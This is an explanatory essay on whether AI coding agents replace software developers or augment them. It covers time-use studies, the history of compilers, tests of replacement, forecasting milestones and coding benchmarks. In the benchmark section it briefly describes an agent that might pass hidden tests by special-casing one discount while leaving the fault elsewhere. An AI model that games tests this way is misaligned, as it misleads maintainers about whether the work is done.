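# AI and the programmer's job: how to tell replacement from a productivity tool, and what to forecast

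## What software developers do, and how earlier tools changed the work

Software developers find out what people need, design a program to meet that need, write its instructions (the code), check them, put the program into use, and repair it for as long as anyone depends on it. Since the early 2020s, they have had help from AI systems built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code and can turn a plain English description into a working program. These systems have improved so fast that many people now ask whether a company that has them still needs developers.

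Some figures seem to suggest that it does not. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated three quarters of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from half the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that entered the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* cites that figure from Anthropic's own institute and corrects a viral post that had mistaken 80% of the code for 80% of the engineers.

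Yet both companies still employ software engineers. If Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026), because they edit, write the hardest 10%, or supervise a group of models. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and had Claude write all the code he shipped in December 2025, also expects engineers to stay important, though ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important'* adds that Amodei still thinks full automation is coming. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic sells coding tools to companies that employ many engineers.

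Outside the AI companies, the share of AI-written code is lower but still large. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey by the programming-software company JetBrains, asked more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about their previous month's code. On average, they estimated that AI agents had written about 47% of it entirely, and that they themselves had written 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The averages add up to more than 100% because people answered in bands.) About 22% of developers relied on agents for more than 80% of their code. These figures are the developers' own estimates, and even an accurate count would leave out the rest of a developer's work.

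### A refund button, from request to repair

Developers divide the life of a software feature, such as letting a clothes shop's app handle refunds that customers now have to request by phone, into stages. Together these stages are called the software lifecycle: requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance.

A request such as "the app should handle refunds" is too vague to build from. Someone has to ask the owner how many days a customer has to return an item, whether the money goes back to the card or becomes store credit, and whether the shop pays before or after the parcel comes back. They also have to ask how much a customer gets back if she returns one of three shirts bought in a "three for two" offer, which the owner may never have thought about. Settling such questions is the requirements stage. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026)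 describes a traditional division of labour in which requirements engineers draw out and negotiate what the system should do, architects divide it into parts, and developers write the code. In a small firm one developer may do all of it.

The developer then designs the change, deciding, say, to store each refund as a new record and leave the original sale untouched, because the accountant needs to see both. The payment company's computers move the money, and the connection to them may drop after they accept a refund but before their reply arrives. The app is left with no record of whether the customer was paid, and if it sends the request again, it may pay them twice. Developers usually prevent this by attaching a unique number to each refund, so that the payment company can recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

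Next, a person or an AI system writes the code for the button, the rules and the message to the payment company, which might come to a few hundred lines. The Google and Anthropic percentages measure this stage. Testing follows or overlaps with it, and checks things like whether the app refuses a refund on day 31 and what happens if a customer taps the button twice.

Developers save their work in small steps, called commits, and then open a pull request, which proposes a change to the shared code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, describe pull requests as larger submissions of code for review. In code review, a colleague normally reads the change, comments, asks for revisions and finally approves it before it is merged into the shared version. In the shop's case, the reviewer might notice that the staff screen for approving large refunds never checks whether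 the person using it works there. Pichai is describing this step when he says that engineers approve Google's AI-generated code.

Release can be as simple as switching the feature on, though a careful team first gives it to one customer in twenty, watches for trouble, and keeps a way to switch it off. Maintenance goes on for years. For example, the payment company may change the format of its messages. Or a few customers may receive a penny too little because of how the app rounds discounts, and the developer who investigates has to work out why a colleague who has since left wrote the rule that way. In *EngThrive*, an account of how Microsoft measures its developers' productivity, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) class maintenance as work to "run the business", which includes fixing bugs, moving old systems onto new ones, and responding when something breaks at night. They separate it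 from creating new features and from overhead such as status meetings and compliance.

Real projects do not go through the stages in order. The question about the three shirts may well come up during testing, and then the developer has to go back to the owner.

### Where the hours go

Researchers have tried for decades to measure how much of this work is coding. The best-known large study, *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019), collected 5,971 responses over four months from developers at Microsoft, asking each about the previous workday. Its review of earlier research put the share of time that developers spend coding at anywhere from 9% to 61%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) quote this range in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* to argue against the idea that jobs disappear once AI writes the code. The Microsoft developers also spent little time on development.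 According to a summary by DX, a company that studies developer productivity, the researchers found six kinds of workday in the data: testing, bug fixing, coding, collaborating, meeting, and various.

Wilson's short review *The Daily Life of Software Developers* (2021) notes that developers in the study found meetings unproductive only during the development phase. They found them constructive during planning, specification and release. The refund example shows why, since developers can't code the refund until they have met with the shop owner to decide what one returned shirt is worth.

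Newer figures vary nearly as much. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Microsoft developers about sixteen activities. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) followed a small group at the German software company SAP. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI tools in software companies, presents several industry surveys side by side.

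| Where the figure comes from | Developers | Share of working time | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 484 at Microsoft, mid-2024 | about 11% | coding |
| Houck and colleagues | summary of earlier research | about 15% | writing new code |
| IDC (2024) and Atlassian (2025), in *Knowledge Activation* | Atlassian: 3,500 in six countries | 16% in both | application development or active coding |
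| Houck and colleagues | summary of earlier research | 25–30% | new code, testing and debugging |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | 22 at SAP | 29% | writing code |
| A broad count in *Knowledge Activation* | not stated | over 60% | coding plus work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) |

Much of the spread comes from how studies define coding. The 22 SAP developers spent 14% of their week debugging and 10% running tests, so their coding share is 29% without those activities and 53% with them. Most of the narrow measures fall between 11% and 16%. SAP's 29% is an exception, and it comes from a very small sample.

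*Time Warp* gives the fullest breakdown of the rest of the week. Communication and meetings took about 12%, slightly more than coding; debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. In their ideal week, the developers would spend about 20% of their time coding and 15% designing. The survey has three weaknesses: only 8% of the 6,000 people invited completed it, all of them worked for Microsoft, and the company was in the middle of a security drive at the time.

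Such shares are useful for checking claims about productivity. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues summarise an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote a small web server 55.8% faster than those without one. Houck and colleagues warn managers against hearing "56% faster" and expecting 50% more product. If writing new code takes 15% of the day, cutting that time by 56% frees about 8% of the day, assuming all new code can be sped up as much as the web server was.

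Coding fills a sixth of the week, but developers also use AI for some of their other work. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described using AI agents to draft and check requirements documents, debug programs and analyse logs, and one used them to catch up on code changes after paternity leave. Time-use studies therefore can't establish which parts of the job a machine could do.

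### Programmers and developers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Programmers mainly write and test code from someone else's specification. Software developers also analyse what users need and design the program, and most of them write code as well. For example, a developer might work out that a program should issue refunds within 30 days, to the original card, with a unique number for each refund. A programmer would then turn that specification into code.

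Narayanan and Kapoor trace the separate count of programmers back more than two decades, and note that the occupation has been shrinking and pays much less. They take this as evidence that employers had already begun to devalue pure coding before AI arrived. That seems right, but the two occupations are less distinct in offices than in the statistics. JetBrains' questionnaire has a single category for "Developer / Programmer / Software Engineer", which includes roughly 90% of its respondents. A news report about "programmers" may therefore concern the small occupation, the large one, or both.

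### Compilers, libraries and "automatic programming"

Programmers have been moving away from pure coding since the field began. The first programmers wrote machine code, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. Mildred Koss, who programmed the early UNIVAC computer, recalled breaking each process into discrete instructions, assigning every item its own place in memory and managing the flow of data in and out. To add a refund to a customer's balance, a programmer then would have written separate instructions to fetch each number, add them and store the result at a particular address. In a high-level language such as Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, the programmer writes one line, `balance = balance + refund`, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions.

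Libraries, which are collections of code that others have already written and tested, removed another large part of the work. Koss and her colleagues began by reusing their own routines, then moved on to programs that could write parts of other programs. The developer of the refund button uses libraries to encrypt the customer's details and to count thirty days across the end of a month, and would be foolish to write the code for either from scratch.

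At the time, people called much of this "automatic programming". In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas found that in the 1940s the phrase had meant automating the punching of paper tape, and that it later meant compiling languages like Fortran. He concluded that it had "always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language" than programmers then had. Once a technique became routine, people just called it programming. By the measure that Google and Anthropic report, compilers have written nearly all of the world's machine code for decades, and people don't take that as a sign that developers are gone.

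Many of these tools came with the hope that ordinary people would soon do without specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor give Fortran, the business language COBOL and the database language SQL as examples, and write that "it never happened." They think the obstacle was having enough skilled judgement to make good decisions and answer for them, not the grammar of the languages. The number of American programmers, broadly defined, rose from almost none in 1950 to millions.

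Earlier tools did move some tasks from programmers to other people. Analysts who know some SQL answer questions every day that would once have gone to a programmer, and spreadsheets did something similar for accountants. The occupation grew anyway, because cheaper programming led people to want far more programs.

Language models differ from earlier programming tools because they can make some of the decisions about what a program should do, which makes this history less reassuring for developers. A compiler translates exactly what the programmer wrote, so a person still has to decide how refunds work. A language model told to "let customers get refunds" might write code that gives customers thirty days, a limit nobody specified. Frattini and colleagues argue that this is what is new: language-model agents work from incomplete instructions in plain language and fill the gaps, which earlier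 attempts to automate development left to people. They add that this also limits the approach, since an agent can fill a gap wrongly. Fred Brooks's 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" separated working out what a program should do from expressing those decisions in code. The history of compilers and SQL is good evidence about tools that automate the expression, but much weaker evidence about tools that also make some of the decisions.

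The latest version of the old promise is vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. The user describes a program, accepts what the model produces without reading it closely, and asks for changes if something looks wrong. Services such as Lovable and Replit Agent build whole web applications this way. Experienced developers appear to work differently. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which draws on observations of 13 developers and a survey of another 99, found that they kept control of what their AI agents did.

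### Three generations of AI coding tools

Arguments about AI and programming jobs often go wrong because the two sides have different tools in mind. The early GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool that worked only when a person was at the keyboard. It suggested the next few lines in the developer's code editor, and the developer could accept, change or ignore them. Someone who typed the name of a refund function, for example, might get ten plausible lines to go with it.

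Claude Code is an interactive agent. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, see the result and choose its next action. The developer writes "add a refund button to the order page, following the rules in this document", and the agent reads the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the developer watches and corrects. Developers vary in how much work they hand over. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that developers working on large business systems in live use usually gave agents only small tasks, ones that might take "a few dozen seconds to a minute".

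The shop's developer could assign the refund feature to an autonomous agent such as Devin in the evening and find a pull request in the morning. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, name four ways in which agents differ from the older suggestion tools: they work without constant guidance, act across a whole codebase, plan a series of steps, and deliver their work mainly through pull requests. The developer may not look closely at the code until review.

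The amount of work an AI does before a person next looks at it is a better guide to which generation of tool somebody is using than the product's name. Cursor, a code editor, began with suggestions and later added an agent. Claude Code can work while a developer watches or submit pull requests by itself, and Agarwal and colleagues count it among the autonomous tools.

Code output also rose more after firms adopted agents than after they adopted assistants. Chen and Stratton followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. After firms adopted assistants, pull requests rose by about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. After they adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23% and lines of code by 30%.

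Someone has to review those additional pull requests. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI tools in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 people answering both times. 82% of participants said they spent less time writing code. Of six activities, including design, testing and debugging, only code review had come to take more time. These are impressions, not measurements, from a period when agents were still new. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for the work that has grown, which consists of telling the AI what to do, judging its output and correcting its mistakes.

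## Deciding what counts as replacing the job

The engineers in Vella and Blincoe's survey wrote less code and spent more time supervising an AI. Some people would say AI had replaced part of these engineers' jobs, while others would say it had given them a better tool. This disagreement is hard to settle because the two sides often use different tests of replacement. At least six tests are in use, and the same AI system can pass some and fail others.

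### The share of code that AI writes

Technology companies tend to report the share of their code that AI writes, but in different terms. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) counts new code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts merged code that "was authored by Claude". Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 75%, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), and Meta was aiming for a similar share by mid-2026.

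This test is attractive because a company can count lines automatically and track the share from month to month. Figures from different sources are harder to compare. EconoTimes reports Google's 75% alongside a survey by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. The 1,149 technology professionals in that survey put the share at 42% for 2025, but Sonar asked about code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted", a broader category than Google's.

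AI's share of the code can also rise even if developers write as much as before. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, then asks Claude for another 4,000 lines of tests and small internal tools that it never had time for. AI now writes 80% of the team's code, but the developers still write their 1,000 lines. Something like this happens at Anthropic, where staff use Claude for clean-up work they had put off for years.

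More lines of code also don't mean proportionally more useful software. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. It also reports that Claude can usually find its own method once a person has set a goal, but is still much worse than people at choosing goals. Choosing goals is part of many developers' jobs, and line counts don't measure it.

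### From the first request to the last repair

Under the lifecycle test, an AI system replaces a developer only if it handles the whole process, from requirements to maintenance. The test follows from how software engineers define their field. In *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, Alenezi (2026) starts from Ian Sommerville's textbook definition, which covers the whole lifecycle, and concludes that automating the production of code "does not, in itself, automate software engineering".

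Alenezi also draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that the lasting product of a software project is the understanding in the heads of the people who built it. The code records only part of that understanding, and the understanding fades when those people leave. In the example of the clothes shop whose customers received a penny too little, a developer who remembers why the app rounds discounts as it does can fix the fault in minutes, while a newcomer may change the rounding and throw off the accountant's totals. If Naur is right, a system that writes a good first version has done the easier part of the job.

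The lifecycle test matches what an employer pays for better than a line count does, but it is slow to apply. Nobody can know this year whether a new model will maintain an app well for five years, and the owner will probably switch to a newer one long before then. The test can also be too strict. In a large company, a product manager may settle the requirements and another team may handle release, so an AI that did only the design, coding and testing could take a particular developer's whole job without completing the lifecycle.

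The test also needs a rule about who may help, because almost any agent can turn a request into working software if an experienced developer corrects its mistakes.

### No software experts left

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI systems, has the strictest definition of replacement when it comes to human help. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) define full automation as "completely eliminating the need for people with software engineering expertise at tech companies". They say this is far more ambitious than building an AI that can write code, and that it will require a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over any job a person does at a computer as flexibly as a new employee could.

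The standard is so high because software expertise is useful in jobs that don't have "developer" in the title. Once AI can do everything a software engineer does, Erdil and colleagues expect many engineers to move into engineering management, product management or running software companies, until AI can do those jobs too. A company might dismiss all its developers and keep a product manager who used to be one. If it relies on her to notice that a new refund feature could pay customers twice, it still depends on software expertise and, by Mechanize's definition, hasn't automated software engineering.

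Erdil and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell a fully independent engineer from "a tool that saves human engineers time" without ways to grade the work that is hard to test. It is easy to check whether a program passes a set of tests, but much harder to judge whether an AI understood a customer who did not know exactly what she wanted, whether others can maintain its code, and whether it avoided early decisions that are hard to reverse.

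Most of what people worry about could happen before any company meets this definition, which is its weakness. A company that went from 1,000 developers to five on call for emergencies would still need people with software expertise. Erdil and colleagues accept this consequence. They think software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs to be automated and also among the last, because AI will take over some of its tasks early and the rest very late.

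### Milestones for AI companies

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses milestones for when AI will do the coding at a leading AI company. This is a narrower question than when AI will replace programmers, although the milestones sound like tests of the programmer's job.

The original milestone was the "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it by what a company could do with 5% of its computing budget. The company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and on average each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers could run 30,000 agents, and a task that takes its best engineer eight hours would take an agent 16 minutes on average. The tasks include coding an experiment "but not ideation/prioritization", which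 means thinking of experiments and choosing which to run.

A system could therefore reach this milestone without ever talking to a customer like the shop owner. Lifland and Jurkovic list several abilities it would still need to gain first, including working in a codebase of more than 500,000 lines and managing without ready-made tests, starting from "only a vague high-level description of what the project should deliver".

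In December 2025 the AI Futures Project made a less demanding milestone, the "automated coder", its main one. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a project working towards general AI. An AI qualifies if the project would go as fast with AI coders and no human ones as with human coders and no AI, and if the AI uses no more than 5% of the project's computing power.

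The AI Futures Project has since restated the same idea as a choice a company might face. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By the middle of the year, the group's wording was that the company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding".

This choice shows which of the two is worth more alone, but not whether the engineers have become useless. The group's own estimates suggest that they would still be very useful. One of its forecasters expects that, when the milestone arrives, engineers with AI will code about 20 times as fast as engineers without it, and the AI Futures Project's full model gives 32 times. By definition, AI working alone would then be only about as fast as engineers working alone. If the 20-fold estimate is right, a company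 that fired its engineers that day would lose about 95% of its coding speed, because the engineers would be doing the few things that AI still did badly and everything else would have to wait for them.

No company is going to run the experiment, so the group has to infer the milestone from substitutes such as the length of tasks AI can complete, the speed-up engineers report and AI companies' revenue. It admits that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder.

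### Taking the developer away

A simpler test for an employer is whether output would fall if the developer left. The blog Planned Obsolescence applies this test to a whole company. It defines AI research as fully automated when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold it calls "pretty arbitrary".

The post also explains why taking away the people and taking away the machines are separate experiments. Without farm workers, tractors would stand idle and the harvest would fall by 100%, while without machines it would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. So when developers say they could no longer work without AI, this shows that AI is valuable, but not whether it could work without them.

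The author then names three points on the way to full replacement. At "adequacy", machines alone can produce something, however little. At "parity", losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people, which is close to the AI Futures Project's choice between engineers and AI. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders a strong program. In 2026 the author thought AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that agents left to run an AI company alone would get stuck within weeks.

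The employer's test is the closest to a real decision, and a manager can partly carry it out, but the result is easy to misread. If one developer out of ten leaves and output holds up, her colleagues may be working harder, with or without AI. Output can also hold up for a while because the work she did last year is still in use. The shop's app would go on issuing refunds for months after its only developer left, then stop on the day the payment company changed its message format.

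Employers also care about cost. Suppose a developer costs a firm £80,000 a year and the firm would earn £50,000 less without her. Letting her go would leave the firm £30,000 better off, even though its output would fall. A firm may also keep someone whose absence wouldn't reduce output, because a customer or a regulator wants a named person to answer for the software. So knowing whose work AI can do isn't enough to tell who will lose a job.

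### Counting jobs

An economist can set aside how the technology works and compare the number of people in an occupation with the number there would have been without it. If the actual number is lower, there has been labour displacement. This is probably what most people want to know when they ask whether AI is replacing programmers, and it includes effects that nobody could see by watching one developer at work.

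A tool that only assists can displace workers. If 100 developers each become 25% more productive and their customers want no more software than before, 80 developers can do all the work. The other 20 lose their jobs, even though AI has not done any one person's whole job. AI can also do everything a developer would have done without displacing anyone. Suppose the owner of the clothes shop has an agent build and maintain her app. If she would otherwise have kept taking refund requests by phone, no developer is worse off.

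Nobody can observe the world without AI, so researchers have to estimate it, as Chen and Stratton did by comparing early adopters with the rest. They found that the gain in coding did not fully carry over to the amount of software the firms produced or the number of people they employed.

### Automation and augmentation

Economists call it automation when a machine takes over a task that a person used to do, and augmentation when technology makes a person better at a task she still does. Augmentation makes her work more valuable, at least until the price of what she makes falls.

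Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, summarise two influential ways to distinguish work that machines take over from work left to people. Acemoglu and Restrepo separate machines that take over people's tasks from technologies that create new tasks for people. The supervisory work that Vella and Blincoe describe looks like one of these new tasks. Agrawal and colleagues divide decisions into prediction, which machines can do, and judgement, which stays with people. For instance, a program might estimate that a refund request has a 30% chance of being fraudulent and leave a person to decide whether to risk offending an honest customer.

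Quispe and Xu distinguish coding tools by who carries out the work. Developers using the older suggestion tools do the work themselves, whereas an AI agent does it for a developer who specifies the task and verifies the result. The agent automates the coding and augments the developer at the same time.

Their data also show that whether AI augments programmers depends on which programmer one considers. They followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month when a developer first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages she worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Claude Code may not have caused all of this increase, since someone who has just decided to write a program in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install an agent that month. But a Python specialist who can now deliver a program in Rust is more productive, while the Rust specialist she would once have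 asked for help may have less work.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, point out that a chat log rarely shows whether someone handed a task over to AI (automation) or only got help with it (augmentation). They looked instead at about 888,000 files of instructions that people had written for AI agents and shared on GitHub, reasoning that anyone who writes down a procedure for an agent to repeat means to delegate the task. These files are better evidence of automation than chat logs, but they don't show whether AI has replaced a job, because someone can delegate a dozen tasks and still have full-time work.

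### Who gains when AI can work alone

Whether AI can act alone also affects which workers benefit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models this mathematically for knowledge work in general. In the model, people differ in how much they know, have limited time, and produce something only by solving problems, which vary in difficulty. Anyone who gets stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, but helping takes that person's time. Firms therefore sort people into "workers", who do the routine work, and "solvers", who handle the problems the workers can't solve. In a software company, the workers might be junior developers who fix ordinary bugs, and the solver a senior developer they ask about bugs they can't figure out.

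Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, all with the same fixed amount of knowledge. An autonomous AI can do routine work itself and can also give advice. A non-autonomous AI can only advise. They predict different winners:

- **Non-autonomous AI** helps the least knowledgeable people most. It answers their questions cheaply and doesn't compete with them for routine work. It does less for experts, because it competes with them as an adviser and can't take routine work off their hands.
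- **Basic autonomous AI**, which knows about as much as the workers, harms the least knowledgeable. They now compete with it for routine work, and the best solvers leave them to supervise AI agents. The most knowledgeable gain, because they can apply their expertise to a large amount of cheap AI labour.
- **Advanced autonomous AI**, which knows about as much as the solvers, benefits people at both ends. The least knowledgeable get expert help cheaply, and the most knowledgeable have AI do their routine work. Some of the people who used to be solvers move back into routine work.

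A government that allowed AI only to advise would spread the gains more equally, but total output would be lower than with autonomous AI.

The model could explain why studies seem to disagree about whom AI helps. Some experiments, including the one in which developers wrote a web server, found that AI helps less skilled people most. Other research found that it takes work from low-skilled employees and helps highly skilled ones. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the first result is typical of AI that advises people and the second of basic AI that works on its own. If so, experiments with early coding assistants are a poor guide to how agents will affect junior developers.

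This theoretical model simplifies a good deal. It treats AI as having a single level of knowledge, whereas a real system can be better than a senior developer at one task and worse than a trainee at the next. People in the model either work by themselves or join a firm, so it is much more informative about who does which work and who gains than about how many developers will lose their jobs.

### Six tests on four cases

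The table applies the tests to a compiler, an autocomplete tool, an agent whose bug fixes a developer approves, and an agent that builds and maintains the shop owner's app with no developer involved. "Yes" means the case counts as replacement.

| Test | Compiler | Autocomplete tool | Agent with a developer who approves its bug fixes | Shop owner's agent, no developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | Yes, if one counts machine code | Partly: the suggestions that the developer accepts | Yes, for the fixes | Yes: 100% |
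| Lifecycle | No: it only translates | No: it only suggests | No: the developer judges the work | Yes, if the app still works well after years of changes |
| No software experts (Mechanize) | No | No | No: approving a fix properly takes expertise | Yes for this shop, no for technology companies |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | No: without people it has nothing to translate | No: without people it has nothing to complete | Unclear: it depends on what the agent could do alone | Not applicable: the shop is not an AI company |
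| Employer's | No: output would stop | No: output would stop | Depends on how many bad fixes the developer catches | Yes, if the shop used to pay a developer and the app is as good without one |
| Economist's | Probably not: the occupation grew enormously | Depends on hiring across the industry | Depends on hiring across the industry | Only if the owner would otherwise have paid a developer |

The compiler counts as replacement only by the share of code, which is a good reason to reject that test.

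Most of the uncertain answers are about the agent whose fixes a developer approves, because the answer depends on what her review contributes. With the same agent, she might reject one fix in ten because it would have corrupted customers' records, which is essential work, or she might approve everything after a glance, in which case the company could remove her and notice no difference.

The same agent can also replace a programmer in one place and assist one in another. Suppose the shop owner tells it that some customers' refunds are a penny short. It fixes the rounding error, and she tries a few refunds to make sure. At a bank, the same agent makes the same fix, but a developer notices that it would change figures the bank has already reported to the tax authority, so she sends it back. The shop didn't need a developer because the app was small, a mistake would do little harm, and the owner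 could see for herself whether a refund was right. None of these conditions is a property of the AI, so a claim that a system "can replace programmers" is incomplete unless it specifies which programmers and where.

Quispe and Xu's model assumes that an agent's work is worth nothing to somebody who can't specify and verify it, which rules out the shop owner's case. That is reasonable for the professional developers they studied. For everyone else, it assumes an answer to the question of whether they still need a programmer, because the owner can specify a refund policy and verify a refund without reading any code. She can't verify whether the app stores card details safely, and a good test of replacement has to cover that too.

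### The definition from here on

From here on, replacing a developer's job means **whole-job automation**, in which an AI system in a particular setting handles all the software work from requirements to maintenance without involving anyone who has software skills. This definition combines the lifecycle test with Mechanize's rule about experts, but applies them to one shop, team or company at a time. It doesn't require an AI that could do every other job at a computer.

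Software skills here mean the ability to read code, judge a design or work out why a program has failed. The shop owner's knowledge of her own refund policy isn't a software skill, however many instructions she gives the agent. If she calls a freelance developer twice a year, she is still relying on software skills, even if the calls are short.

AI assists when a person does a task with its help, and it automates a task when it does the task itself and people keep the rest of the job. If the owner's agent runs her app for two years and she then has to pay someone to reconnect the app to the payment company, the agent has automated nearly all of the tasks but has not replaced the job. Labour displacement, a change in the number of jobs, is a separate matter that can result from assistance, task automation or replacement of the job.

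## Testing an AI system on the whole job

To replace a developer, an AI system has to turn a request as vague as "the app should handle refunds" into working software and keep it working for years, without help from anyone who has software skills. None of the tests described here covers all of that. Most are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and each covers a few stages of the lifecycle and leaves the rest to people. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what people did before the agent started and how its work was judged.

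### Unclear and changing requirements

Good tests are scarcest for the requirements stage, because benchmarks usually begin with a finished description of what to build. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects, but included only those with a complete written brief and left out work that requires talking to the client. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested coding agents on long series of requests. Language models wrote each request from tests that human developers had already written, and three families of models then checked the request against those tests until all three accepted the same wording.

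This makes the scoring fair, since an agent can't fail because nobody gave it the information it needed. But it also means no agent in either study had to work with a shop owner who hadn't thought about what one returned shirt is worth.

The nearest evidence comes from tasks that call for judgement. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, added some to its tests in November 2026. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers also have to decide what is worth building, although designing an evaluation for researchers is quite different from interviewing a shop owner.

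An employer could build a better test from features it has already finished. One person plays the customer and keeps a private list of everything the firm eventually learned about the feature, including the awkward cases. The agent gets a one-sentence request and may ask questions, but the customer answers only what it asks. Halfway through, the customer changes her mind about something. The firm then scores the finished software against the private list. A dozen such trials would take a lot of staff time, which is probably one reason benchmarks skip this stage.

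### Coding: from bug fixes to whole features

For several years the standard test of coding was SWE-bench, which gives an AI agent a bug report from a public project and the code as it stood before the bug was fixed. After the agent edits the code, a grading program runs tests the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass, which checks that the agent has not broken something else.

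The tasks were small. SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 tasks, has 189 words of description and 14 changed lines per task, according to Cuadron and Gupta's comparison of benchmarks. Newer benchmarks have much larger changes, with 170 lines per task in SWE-bench Pro and about 700 to 800 in DeepSWE and FeatureBench. Small, well-described changes no longer separate good agents from bad ones. The ten agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed an average of 95% of requests when they handled them one at a time.

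A project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, may reject a change that passes every test. A news summary of METR's work, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that had passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. This is a secondhand account of work on earlier models, so the exact share matters less than the reasons.

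In the case of the customers who received a penny too little, an agent could add an exception for the one discount named in the bug report. That fix would pass if the hidden tests covered only that discount. A maintainer would see that every other discount still has the fault, and that the next developer will have to work out why one discount has its own rule.

### What maintainers did with agents' pull requests

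Public projects offer a more realistic test, because the maintainers have to maintain the code they accept. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 pull requests that five agents opened in 489 popular Python projects and that were merged or closed by November 2025. The projects merged 77% of them.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Share merged |
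|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 38% |

These acceptance rates should not be read as a ranking of the agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) studied an overlapping collection from the first half of 2025 and found that 57.7% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only about 40% of all the agents' pull requests drew a review or comment from anyone other than their author. A pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of whoever started the agent, so a developer who sets Codex to work on her own project and merges the result a minute later adds to Codex's acceptance rate.

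How an agent's pull requests fare depends on the project as well as the agent. Differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long an agent's pull request waited for an outcome, even after Russo allowed for the agent, the size of the change and other visible differences. Projects also differed more in how they treated agents' pull requests than in how they treated people's. An agent that people use mostly in relaxed projects will therefore look better than one they use mostly in strict projects.

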